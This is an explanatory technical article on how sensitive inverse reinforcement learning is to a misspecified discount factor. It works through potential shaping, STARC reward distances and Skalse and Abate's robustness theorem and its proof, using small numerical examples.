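# Sensitivity of inverse reinforcement learning to a misspecified discount factor

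## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and where does the discount factor enter?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from its behaviour. The input is a record of that behaviour, such as a driver's steering or a doctor's prescriptions. The output is a reward function, which assigns each step the agent could take a number for how good it is for the agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a known reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

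Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about patience. A person who turns down a small gain today for a larger one next month may be patient and want the larger gain moderately, or impatient and want it very much, and the behaviour is the same either way. The discount factor expresses patience as a number, and IRL methods commonly fix it in advance. If the chosen value is wrong, the error distorts the inferred reward.

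### States, rewards and discounting

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function τ that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the discounted return of that trajectory is

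G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy's score is its expected return, J(π). Ranking all policies by this score gives the policy ordering. This ordering matters more in what follows than which policy is best.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still count. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The weights shrink gradually, with no sharp cut-off at the horizon. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight, and one fifty steps away keeps about 0.5%.

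Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 at once, or wait and collect a reward of 10 five steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9 at the moment of choice, so the agent waits. With γ = 0.8, it is worth only about 3.3, so the agent takes the 5. The choice flips at γ ≈ 0.87, even though the reward function stays the same.

Most formulas in the field use the optimal action value Q⋆(s, a), the return an agent can expect by taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. It satisfies a recursive equation, the Bellman equation:

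Q⋆(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γ · max over a′ of Q⋆(S′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over the possible next states S′. In the example with γ = 0.9, the action values at the start are 5 for taking and 5.9 for waiting.

### Two uses of an inferred reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem for MDPs as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. According to a recent review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted both to model how humans and animals learn and to obtain a reward function for building an agent that behaves well in some domain. Copying the policy directly would also serve the second purpose, but Ng and Russell chose to infer the reward because it is often a much more compact description of behaviour. A policy has to specify what to do in every state,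 whereas a reward can be as brief as "get to the target and use little fuel".

These purposes correspond to two uses with very different demands. The first is imitation, for which any reward that leads to the right behaviour is good enough. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

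The second use is to learn what the agent actually wants, which is often called preference elicitation and is close to what economists call revealed preference. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) lists labour economists who want the utility function behind workers' job choices, and health economists who want to quantify the trade-off between risk and benefit in physicians' treatment decisions. In such cases, a reward that reproduces the behaviour for the wrong reasons is a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the central theoretical work on wrong discount factors, is concerned mainly with this use, so its standard of success is strict.

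### Three models of behaviour, and the place of γ in each

An IRL method infers a reward function by inverting a behavioural model, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Three models dominate the literature, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the formulas for all of them.

Under **optimality**, the agent takes only actions with the highest Q⋆. If several actions tie, a common convention is that the agent picks each with equal probability. The discount factor enters only through the Bellman equation for Q⋆.

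Under **Boltzmann rationality**, the agent is noisily optimal. Better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q⋆(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′

The temperature parameter β sets how noisy the behaviour is, from nearly random when β is near zero to nearly optimal when β is large. The discount factor γ again enters through Q⋆. With β = 1, the agent in the example above waits about 71% of the time if γ = 0.9 and about 15% if γ = 0.8.

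Under **maximum causal entropy**, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its behaviour random:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

H is Shannon entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability evenly over the actions, and α is the weight of the bonus. The best policy under this objective has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policy, with 1/α in place of β and with a "soft" action value in place of Q⋆:

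Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γ α log Σ exp(Q_soft(S′, a′)/α) ]

A smooth approximation now replaces the maximum over next actions, and γ discounts future randomness as well as future reward. A Boltzmann agent values each action as if all its later choices will be perfect, even though they will be noisy, whereas a maximum-entropy agent accounts for the variation in its later choices. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a choice between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster as long as the traveller never misses a connection. A traveller of limited rationality may sensibly prefer the direct train, and the entropy term roughly captures that preference.

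Economists derived the same equations from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent is fully rational, but the utility of each action includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) with mean zero and unit scale, the model yields the same policy as maximum causal entropy with α = 1. Even unlimited observed behaviour therefore cannot distinguish the two models, so results in one field about what can be inferred from behaviour also apply in the other.

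In each of these models, a wrong noise parameter does far less harm than a wrong γ. Under Boltzmann rationality, only the product of β and Q⋆ matters, and Q⋆ grows in proportion to the reward. A learner that assumes half the true β therefore infers a reward twice as large, which leaves the ratios between rewards unchanged. Changing γ scales rewards unevenly, because the factor for a reward t steps away depends on t. All three models also assume exponential discounting, with the same factor for each further step of delay, although much behavioural research describes people as discounting hyperbolically.

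### Why behaviour never fixes one reward

Even with the right behavioural model and unlimited data, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If an optimal agent with γ = 0.9 waits in the example, we can infer only that the later reward is at least about 8.5, since 8.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5. It could be 10 or 10,000. A reward function that is zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every policy optimal.

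Noisy behaviour carries more information, since the frequencies of the actions show how much better one action is than another. They show only this because, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, the policy depends on the values of the actions only through their differences within a state. Raising the value of every action in a state by the same amount therefore leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. The reward can be changed systematically to shift the values in exactly this way.

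Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described it for a practical purpose. Engineers often add extra rewards to speed up training, and the additions sometimes teach the agent the wrong thing. The safe additions turned out to be those that derive from a potential, an arbitrary function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping replaces a reward R₁ by

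R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is harmless, add up the extra terms along a trajectory, each with its discount weight:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀). This change depends only on the starting state, so every policy's score shifts by the same constant and the policy ordering stays the same. Adding a constant k to every reward is a special case, with Φ equal to −k/(1−γ) in every state.

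The cancellation works only if the γ in the shaping formula is the γ that weights the steps. Suppose the shaping uses γ₁ and the agent, or the person judging the policy, discounts with γ₂. The same sum then comes to

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) · [ Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + … ]

The leftover term in brackets depends on the policy, because the policy determines which states the agent visits. The term is proportional to γ₁ − γ₂, which may be tiny, but it can still be large because Φ is arbitrary. For example, if one state has a potential of 100, all others have zero, and γ₁ = 0.9, shaping gives the agent a reward of 90 when it enters that state and −100 when it leaves one step later. Discounted to the time of entry, these rewards sum to zero at a discount factor of 0.9 but to −5 at 0.95, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the state.

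Under maximum causal entropy, when the reward depends only on state and action, all of the ambiguity is potential shaping. Kang restates the theorem, which the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002, that if the transitions and the discount factor stay fixed, two reward functions lead to the same policy if and only if they differ by a potential. For finite-horizon problems, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, where rewards can also differ on events of probability zero without changing the policy.

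Economists commonly remove the ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in each state. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, and the analyst wrote its cost into the model. The proof that an anchor determines the other rewards relies on the observed policy, the transitions and the discount factor γ, so the anchor determines the potential only if the analyst already has the right γ.

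### The changes that preserve the policy ordering

Two more changes to a reward leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The first, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, changes the rewards for different next states but keeps their average the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, then rewards of 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 2 and 2 all give the same average, and the agent can't control which outcome occurs. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value. Which redistributions are permissible depends on the transition function τ, just as permissible shaping depends on γ. The second change is positive scaling, which multiplies the whole reward by a positive number.

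Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the list is complete. If the sets of states and actions are finite and every state is reachable, two reward functions produce the same policy ordering if and only if some combination of potential shaping with γ, redistribution with τ and positive scaling turns one into the other.

Potential shaping and redistribution are the only changes to the reward that leave the Boltzmann policy unchanged, and the same is true of the maximum-entropy policy. By the theorem above, a learner with the right model, transitions and discount factor will therefore infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly, whichever of the fitting rewards the algorithm returns. But two rewards can agree on the best policy and rank the others differently, so purely optimal behaviour does not determine the ordering except in an environment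 with one state and two actions.

For the noisy models, the rewards that fit the behaviour under the learner's γ are shaped versions of one another. Under any other γ, these rewards need not produce the same behaviour.

### How to measure the error of an inferred reward

A claim that an inferred reward is "nearly right" needs a measure of distance between reward functions. Euclidean distance, which treats each reward function as a list of numbers, is misleading because it doesn't reflect how the rewards rank policies. It is large between R and 100R, which rank all policies identically, and almost zero between εR and −εR for a very small number ε, although these rank all policies in opposite order.

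Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that avoid the problem by standardising both rewards before comparing them. The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. The version in Skalse and Abate's sensitivity analysis has three steps:

1. Take all the rewards that differ from R by potential shaping and redistribution, and pick the one with the smallest Euclidean length. There is always exactly one. Rewards that differ only in these two ways now coincide.
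2. Divide the result by its length, so that it has length 1. This removes differences of scale. (If the result is zero, leave it at zero.)
3. Take the Euclidean distance between the two standardised rewards and halve it.

In an example with one state and three actions, shaping can only add a constant to all three rewards, so the first step amounts to subtracting the average. If the true reward is (3, 0, 0) and the inferred one is (3, 2, 1), this gives (2, −1, −1) and (1, 0, −1). After scaling to length 1, these vectors are 30 degrees apart, and half the distance between their tips is about 0.26. The reward (300, 0, 0) has distance 0 from the true one, and (0, 3, 3) has distance 1.

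A STARC distance of 0 means that two rewards have the same policy ordering, and a distance of 1 means that they have opposite orderings. A trivial reward, which gives every policy the same value, is at distance 0.5 from every non-trivial reward. An error of 0.5 is therefore large, since the inferred reward may be no closer to the true reward than a trivial one is. Skalse and Abate also describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, which is a little loose. By their formula, standardised rewards are about 0.71 apart at a right angle and 0.5 apart at 60 degrees.

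The distance earns its place through its link to regret, the true reward lost by acting on the wrong reward function. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the inferred one, and suppose someone moves from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ because R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss is at most proportional to the distance d between the rewards:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

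The bracket is the gap between the best and worst scores that any policy can reach under the true reward, so the bound limits the loss as a share of that gap. They also prove a lower bound. For every pair of rewards, there are two such policies for which the loss is at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂). U and L are positive constants that do not depend on the two rewards. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and any other distance that satisfies both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

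The three-action example shows how demanding the worst-case standard is. The inferred reward (3, 2, 1) ranks the correct action highest, so an agent that fully optimised it would lose nothing. But it gives the same value to always taking the second action as to mixing the first and third equally. Under the true reward (3, 0, 0), moving from the mixture to the second action loses half of the total possible gain. The bound covers partial improvements like this as well as full optimisation, which is appropriate when nobody knows how far, or from what starting point, a system will optimise the inferred reward.

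Angles between rewards track regret for a geometric reason. Each policy has a list of discounted visit counts, which record how often it makes each transition, with a visit at time t weighted by γᵗ. The policy's score is the sum of these counts multiplied by the corresponding rewards. The discount factor γ affects only the counts, so changing it reshapes the set of visit counts used to rank policies under any reward, true or inferred.

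The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues also tested how well the distances predict regret in ordinary cases, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. They measured regret only as the loss from adopting the policy that is optimal for the wrong reward. Its correlation with distance was 0.856 for one of the STARC distances and 0.873 for a variant that measures length by absolute values. In large environments, the distance has to be estimated from samples, and noise distorts the estimate badly. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a potential-shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2, though the true distance is zero. The estimates still ranked the tested rewards correctly.

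An older measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), is unaffected by potential shaping and scale but changes when reward is redistributed over next states. Two rewards with identical policy orderings can therefore lie at almost the maximum EPIC distance. Skalse and Abate did not use EPIC because none of the standard behavioural models can distinguish such rewards, so all of them would fail the test even without misspecification.

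### Three discount factors

The formulas up to this point contain a single γ, but an application of IRL involves three, and they need not be equal.

- The demonstrator's discount factor, γ_D, is the one the observed agent uses. It shapes the behaviour that the learner sees.
- The assumed discount factor, γ_A, is the one in the learner's behavioural model. It determines which rewards the learner regards as fitting that behaviour.
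- The evaluation discount factor, γ_E, is the one under which somebody judges or uses the inferred reward. It fixes the policy ordering that counts as correct, and it is the γ in the STARC distance.

The right γ_E depends on the question being asked. If the question is whether the inferred reward ranks policies as the demonstrator would, γ_E should equal γ_D. If a system plans with the same discount factor it assumed during learning, γ_E equals γ_A. If the planner has its own time horizon, γ_E takes a third value.

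The choice between a reward of 5 now and 10 after five steps shows how the three interact. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 and γ_D = 0.9 waits 71% of the time. Suppose the learner assumes γ_A = 0.8 and, for simplicity, already knows β and the immediate reward. To explain the same 71% rate with the lower discount factor, it has to infer a later reward of about 18 instead of 10.

The two errors cancel exactly for imitation, so a planner that uses the inferred 18 with γ = 0.8 and the same β will also wait 71% of the time. But 18 is wrong as a description of what the demonstrator wants, and how much this matters depends on γ_E. At γ_E = 0.9, waiting is better under both the true and the inferred reward. At γ_E = 0.8, waiting is still better under the inferred reward, but taking the 5 is better under the true reward because the later reward is worth only 3.3. A change in the environment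 can expose the error even at γ_E = 0.9. If the delay grows from five steps to ten, waiting is worth 3.5 under the true reward and 6.3 under the inferred reward, so taking the 5 is better only under the true reward.

The gap between 0.9 and 0.8 is large, halving the effective horizon from ten steps to five. A much smaller gap does proportionally less harm in this example, because the learner has only one number to infer. But Skalse and Abate prove that when the whole reward function is unknown, no gap is small enough to guarantee a small error, whatever the value of γ_E.

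## Why does even a tiny error in the discount factor remove the guarantee?

Potential shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies only under the discount factor used in the shaping. A learner that assumes the wrong γ therefore treats the wrong set of rewards as interchangeable, and some rewards in that set are very far from the true reward.

Skalse and Abate explain the mechanism with a three-state environment. The agent starts in s₀ and ends in s₂, going either directly or by a detour through s₁. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, while the detour gives 0 for entering s₁ and 2 for leaving it. An agent with γ_D = 0.95 values the detour at 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so it takes the detour.

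A learner watches this agent but assumes γ_A = 0.96. The true reward still fits the behaviour, because the detour is worth 1.92 under the learner's assumption. Every reward that differs from the true one by shaping with 0.96 also fits. For example, a potential of −100 at s₁ and zero elsewhere changes the reward for entering s₁ to 0.96 × (−100) = −96 and the reward for leaving it to 2 + 100 = 102.

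| Reward | Direct route | Detour at γ = 0.96 | Detour at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0, then 2 | 1 | 1.92 | 1.9 |
| Shaped: −96, then 102 | 1 | −96 + 97.92 = 1.92 | −96 + 96.9 = 0.9 |

At 0.96 the two rewards give every action the same advantage over its alternatives, so they lead to the same behaviour under all three standard models. At 0.95, the discount factor the agent really uses, the shaped reward favours the direct route, so a learner that returned it would get the agent's preference backwards. Because the agent has only one choice to make here, the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders and their STARC distance is 1, the maximum. Anyone who planned with the shaped reward at 0.95 would pick the worst policy under the true reward.

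Noisy behaviour does not restore the guarantee. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes the detour about 71% of the time. To explain that rate exactly at 0.96, the learner needs a reward of about 1.98 for leaving s₁ instead of 2. This reward function is nearly right, but shaping it as before gives −96 and then 101.98, which predicts the same 71%. At 0.95 the shaped version values the detour at 0.88, again less than 1. Both reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, so the learner cannot use the behaviour to choose the better one.

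### Why a smaller gap does not help

In general, shaping with γ_A and a potential x at s₁ adds γ_A·x to the reward for entering s₁ and subtracts x from the reward for leaving it. Judged at γ_D, the value of the detour changes by

γ_A·x − γ_D·x = (γ_A − γ_D)·x

The detour is ahead by 0.9 under the true reward, so the preference reverses once the size of x exceeds 0.9/|γ_A − γ_D|, with the sign of x chosen to make the change negative. Cutting the gap to a tenth of its size makes the necessary potential ten times larger:

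| Assumed γ_A | Gap from 0.95 | Potential at s₁ | Rewards on the detour | Detour at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.01 | −100 | −96, then 102 | 0.9 |
| 0.951 | 0.001 | −1,000 | −951, then 1,002 | 0.9 |
| 0.9501 | 0.0001 | −10,000 | −9,501, then 10,002 | 0.9 |

If the learner assumes too low a discount factor, the potential has to be positive. With γ_A = 0.94 and a potential of 100, the detour gives rewards of 94 and then −98, which are again worth 0.9 in total at a discount factor of 0.95.

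With a better estimate of γ, the misleading rewards must therefore be larger, but they still exist as long as rewards can be arbitrarily large. They also look strange, with a huge loss followed by a huge gain, or the reverse. Limiting the size of rewards, or using a learner that favors simple rewards, could rule them out, but the theorem assumes neither.

### What a guarantee would have to promise

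Skalse and Abate define ε-robustness to state the result in general. Let f be the learner's behavioural model, g the process that produces the behaviour, and R* the true reward. The learner sees the whole policy g(R*), as it would with unlimited data, and returns some reward R_h that explains this policy under its own model, so that f(R_h) = g(R*). When the discount factor is wrong, f and g are the same kind of model, one with γ_A and the other with γ_D.

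The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold, where d is the distance between rewards:

1. Accuracy: if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε. Whatever the true reward R₂ is, and whichever fitting reward R₁ the learner returns, the error is at most ε.
2. Discrimination: if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε. The error would also be at most ε if the learner's model were correct.
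3. Coverage: Im(g) ⊆ Im(f), which means that for every R₁ there is an R₂ with f(R₂) = g(R₁). The learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
4. Difference: f ≠ g. Otherwise there is no misspecification to be robust to.

Accuracy is the core of the definition. The discrimination condition excludes models that are accurate only by luck, which Skalse and Abate illustrate with four rewards. R₁ and R₂ are close together, as are R₃ and R₄, but the two pairs are far apart. The learner's model predicts policy π₁ for R₁, π₂ for both R₂ and R₃, and π₃ for R₄, so observing π₂ would not reveal whether the reward was R₂ or R₃. Now suppose the real process produces π₁ from R₁ and R₂, and π₃ from R₃ and R₄. The learner then never observes π₂, and all its answers are accurate. It would be odd to call this model robust, since its accuracy depends on the real process never producing π₂.

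Coverage fails, for instance, when the learner assumes a deterministic agent but observes one whose choices vary. No reward fits the observed behavior, so the learner's output depends on the algorithm. A Boltzmann model with a wrong discount factor still satisfies coverage, because under any γ it can produce every policy that gives every action a positive probability. If such a model is not ε-robust to a wrong γ, it must fail the accuracy or discrimination condition.

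### The theorem

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 4 applies to any behavioural model that is invariant to potential shaping, meaning that shaping a reward with the model's own γ leaves the predicted policy unchanged. If γ_A ≠ γ_D, the model with γ_A is not ε-robust to misspecification with the model with γ_D for any ε below 0.5. This holds for every γ_E and every environment with a non-trivial transition function.

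A transition function is trivial if, in each state, all actions lead to the same probabilities for the next state. In such an environment, the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so discounting doesn't affect which policies are best. The theorem applies to any environment in which actions affect the probabilities for the next state, even if they do so in only one state.

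Optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are all invariant to potential shaping, and Skalse and Abate expect the same of any model with exponential discounting. The theorem matters least for the optimality model, which already fails the discrimination condition for small ε because optimal behaviour does not determine the policy ordering even when γ is right. The two noisy models, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, guarantee an error of zero when γ_A, γ_D and γ_E all agree, but if γ_A and γ_D differ even slightly, they cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

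Even a guarantee of 0.5 would be worth little, since a learner could meet it by ignoring the behaviour and always inferring the zero reward.

### The proof

The proof needs a reward that has no effect on behaviour under one discount factor but affects the ranking of policies under another. Skalse and Abate call this reward R†, and its construction, from their 2023 paper, starts with a state s that the agent can visit more or less often, depending on its policy. They show that such a state exists whenever the transition function is non-trivial. If the agent could not influence how often it visits any state, all policies would score the same under every reward that depends only on the current state. They use an optimality condition from Ng and Russell to deduce that this can happen only if the choice of action never affects the next state.

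Shaping the zero reward with a discount factor γ and a potential of 1 at s and 0 elsewhere gives a reward R†. It assigns γ to each step into s, −1 to each step out of s, and γ − 1 to each step that stays in s. In the three-state example, R† assigns 0.96 to entering s₁ and −1 to leaving it, and the shaped reward in the first table is the true reward minus 100 times R†.

Because R† comes from shaping with γ, adding any multiple of it to any reward leaves the predicted policy unchanged:

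f_γ(R + αR†) = f_γ(R) for every reward R and every number α

To see how R† ranks policies under a different discount factor γ′, let n(π) be the discounted number of times that policy π steps into s, with a step at time t weighted by γ′ᵗ. Let p be the probability that the agent starts in s. Every step out of s comes either at the very start or exactly one step after a step into s, so the discounted number of steps out is p + γ′·n(π). The score of π under R† is then

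J†(π) = γ·n(π) − [p + γ′·n(π)] = (γ − γ′)·n(π) − p

If γ′ = γ, every policy scores −p, so R† is trivial. Otherwise, a policy's score depends on how often it visits s. If γ > γ′, an agent maximizing R† visits s as much as possible, and an agent maximizing −R† avoids it.

The formula also shows why the size of the gap between γ and γ′ doesn't matter. It multiplies n(π) by the same factor, γ − γ′, for every policy, so a gap of 0.0001 produces the same ranking as a gap of 0.1, only with smaller differences in score. STARC distance ignores scale, so it is the same in both cases.

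R† and −R† rank all policies in opposite orders under γ′, so the distance between them is 1. But under γ, both differ from the zero reward only by potential shaping, so f_γ(R†) = f_γ(−R†), which means that an agent that discounts with γ behaves the same way with either reward.

The last ingredient is a lemma about what robustness would imply for the real process g. If f is ε-robust to misspecification with g, and two true rewards R₁ and R₂ lead to the same behaviour under g, then R₁ and R₂ are at most 2ε apart. By the coverage condition, some reward R₃ explains that behaviour under the learner's model. By the accuracy condition, R₃ lies within ε of R₁ and within ε of R₂. The triangle inequality does the rest:

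d(R₁, R₂) ≤ d(R₁, R₃) + d(R₃, R₂) ≤ 2ε

If two rewards with the same behaviour are at distance 1 from each other, then 1 ≤ 2ε, so ε is at least 0.5, which gives the 0.5 in the theorem.

Since γ_A and γ_D differ, γ_E must differ from at least one of them, and the proof works in every case. Why the guarantee fails depends on whose discount factor is used to judge the result.

### Judging by the demonstrator's discount factor

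Suppose γ_E = γ_D, so that the inferred reward counts as correct if it ranks policies as the demonstrator would. If R† is constructed with γ_A, the learner's model predicts the same policy for R† and −R†. But these two rewards rank policies in opposite orders under γ_E, so the discrimination condition fails for every ε below 1.

The error removes the guarantee of accuracy as well as discrimination, so the problem is not confined to what would happen if the learner's model were correct. If a reward R_h fits the behaviour, then R_h + αR† also fits for every α. When α is large, the added term dominates, and the ranking under γ_E approaches that of R† if α is positive and that of −R† if α is negative. These two extremes are at distance 1 from each other, so any true reward R* is at least 0.5 away from one of them. For a non-trivial R*, this lower bound is about 0.71, because a standardised reward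 that is equally far from two opposites is at a right angle to both.

This argument holds for any true reward R*. Even if R* is as ordinary as the one in the three-state example, the learner's list of candidates contains a very bad reward, and the learner has no grounds for rejecting it.

### Judging by the learner's discount factor

If instead γ_E = γ_A, as when a system plans with the same γ that it assumed during learning, then for the two noisy models all the rewards that fit the behaviour have the same policy ordering under γ_E. The ordering therefore does not depend on which of these rewards the learner infers.

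The problem now comes from the demonstrator's behavior. If R† is constructed with γ_D, demonstrators with rewards R† and −R† behave identically, even though the two rewards are opposites under γ_E. The learner must give the same answer for both, and that answer cannot be close to both rewards. By the lemma, the accuracy condition therefore fails for every ε below 0.5. Under the noisy models, the error for this pair is exactly 0.5, because the demonstrator chooses at random and the learner infers that the demonstrator has no preferences.

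Other true rewards lead to larger errors. Suppose a demonstrator with γ_D = 0.95 receives 95 for entering s₁ and −98 for leaving it. At 0.95 the detour is worth 95 − 93.1 = 1.9, so this agent behaves like the one with the rewards 0 and 2. The learner, assuming 0.96, infers a reward under which the detour is better than the direct route. But at 0.96 the demonstrator's true reward makes the detour worth only 95 − 94.08 = 0.92, less than the direct route's 1, so the inferred ordering is the reverse of the true one.

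This failure occurs only if the demonstrator's actual rewards are large and almost cancel, so only an assumption about the demonstrator can help restore the guarantee. If γ_E = γ_D, the guarantee can fail merely because the learner considers such rewards possible, and a sensible choice among the rewards that fit can help.

### The weaker result of 2023 and the general one

Skalse and Abate first studied wrong discount factors in 2023, with a cruder standard of success. They sorted rewards into equivalence classes instead of measuring distances, and asked whether the inferred reward would land in the same class as the true one. They defined the classes in two ways, grouping rewards with the same policy ordering or rewards with the same optimal policies. They proved that when γ is wrong, a model invariant to potential shaping doesn't guarantee the right class under either definition, again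 for any γ_E and any non-trivial transition function.

The proof uses the same controllable state s. Shaping with γ and a potential X at s changes a policy's score under γ′ by X times J†(π). Some optimal policy and some suboptimal one visit s to different degrees, so an X of the right sign and large enough magnitude gives the suboptimal policy a higher score than the optimal one.

Unlike the result about the whole policy ordering, this version shows that a planner that finds the best policy for the inferred reward may choose one that is not optimal for the true reward. But equivalence classes don't measure the size of an error. Two rewards count as different even if they disagree only about two policies of almost equal value, so the result left open whether a nearly correct γ would give a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate guessed that the inferred ordering would "presumably" be similar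 to the true one, and left the question for further work. Their later theorem with STARC distances shows that this similarity is not guaranteed.

In the long paper that followed in 2024, Skalse and Abate trace both versions to an ambiguity that exists even without misspecification. For any policy that the model can produce under γ₁, the set of rewards that would produce it contains pairs whose distance, measured under a different discount factor γ₂, is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. No observed behaviour is therefore informative enough to rule out such pairs. Even a learner with exactly the right γ has no guarantee if somebody then uses the inferred reward with a different one, as when an engineer infers a reward from patient experts and gives it to a planner with a shorter horizon.

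The theorem depends little on the details of the behavioural model. An action's advantage is the difference between its optimal action value and that of the best action in the same state, and potential shaping leaves this difference unchanged. Any model that derives behaviour from these advantages is therefore invariant to shaping, however it accounts for noise or mistakes. Making the model of human error more realistic does not restore the guarantee as long as the model discounts exponentially with the wrong γ.

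Skalse and Abate also argue that assumptions about the true reward would not change their negative results, because for every true reward there is a distant reward that produces the same behaviour. This argument is convincing when γ_E differs from γ_A, since the learner might then return the distant reward. It is too strong when γ_E = γ_A, because the distant reward is then another reward that the demonstrator might have had, and an assumption that excludes it removes that counterexample.

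### How much the theorem establishes

The definition of ε-robustness covers all rewards, so a single bad pair of rewards violates it. Skalse and Abate prove that there is no worst-case guarantee when rewards are unrestricted and the learner may return any reward that fits. They do not prove that the typical error is large, or that any particular algorithm would return a reward like −96 followed by 102. They describe their analysis as worst-case and suggest a probabilistic alternative, but the theorem does not establish whether the error is small with high probability when the true reward comes from a known distribution.

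The theorem already assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's exact policy, so more data would not help. With finite data, the learner must also estimate the policy, which adds another source of error.

The same strict standard also rules out robustness to much more ordinary errors. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model, including both noisy models, can guarantee an error below 1 if the observed policy is off by even a tiny amount. Their counterexample is a pair of agents with the rewards εR and −εR for a very small ε. These rewards are opposite but so small that the agents behave almost identically, and a slight error in observing one makes it look like the other. Any estimate of a policy from a finite sample contains errors of this kind. So failing a worst-case test over all rewards is common in IRL and does not by itself make a method useless.

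The failure under a wrong γ is still more troubling than the confusion between εR and −εR. That confusion arises only because both agents are nearly indifferent between all policies, and one can reasonably assume that a person under study is not. When γ_E = γ_D, a wrong discount factor adds distant candidates for every true reward, including those of people with strong preferences. A wrong transition function has a similar effect. Skalse and Abate prove a parallel theorem for it, with redistribution of reward over next states in place of potential shaping.

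### Why a wrong temperature does no harm

Unlike γ, some parameters can be wrong without removing the guarantee. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that a Boltzmann learner recovers the exact policy ordering however wrong its temperature parameter β is, if the rest of the model is right. The same is true of the weight α in the maximum-entropy model. In the later theorem's terms, both models are ε-robust to these errors for every ε, including zero. This holds for β even if its true value depends on the demonstrator's reward function, so that agents with different goals are noisy to different degrees.

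If the learner only needs to find the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model is robust to much more misspecification. It is enough that the demonstrator gives every action a positive probability and that its most likely actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. The probabilities of the other actions can otherwise follow any pattern. But "optimal" means optimal under the learner's γ, so even this weaker condition does not cover a wrong discount factor.

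A general criterion from Skalse and Abate explains the contrast. If a model f determines the policy ordering when it is correct, as both noisy models do, then f is ε-robust to a different process g exactly when g is equivalent to changing the reward slightly and then applying f. That is, g(R) = f(t(R)) for some transformation t that moves no reward by more than ε.

For a wrong temperature, t multiplies the reward function by a positive constant, so the distance is zero. A wrong discount factor makes t scale some rewards differently from others. In the three-state example with γ_D = 0.95 and γ_A = 0.96, t does not change the reward for entering s₁ but multiplies the reward for leaving it by 0.95/0.96, a reduction of about 1%.

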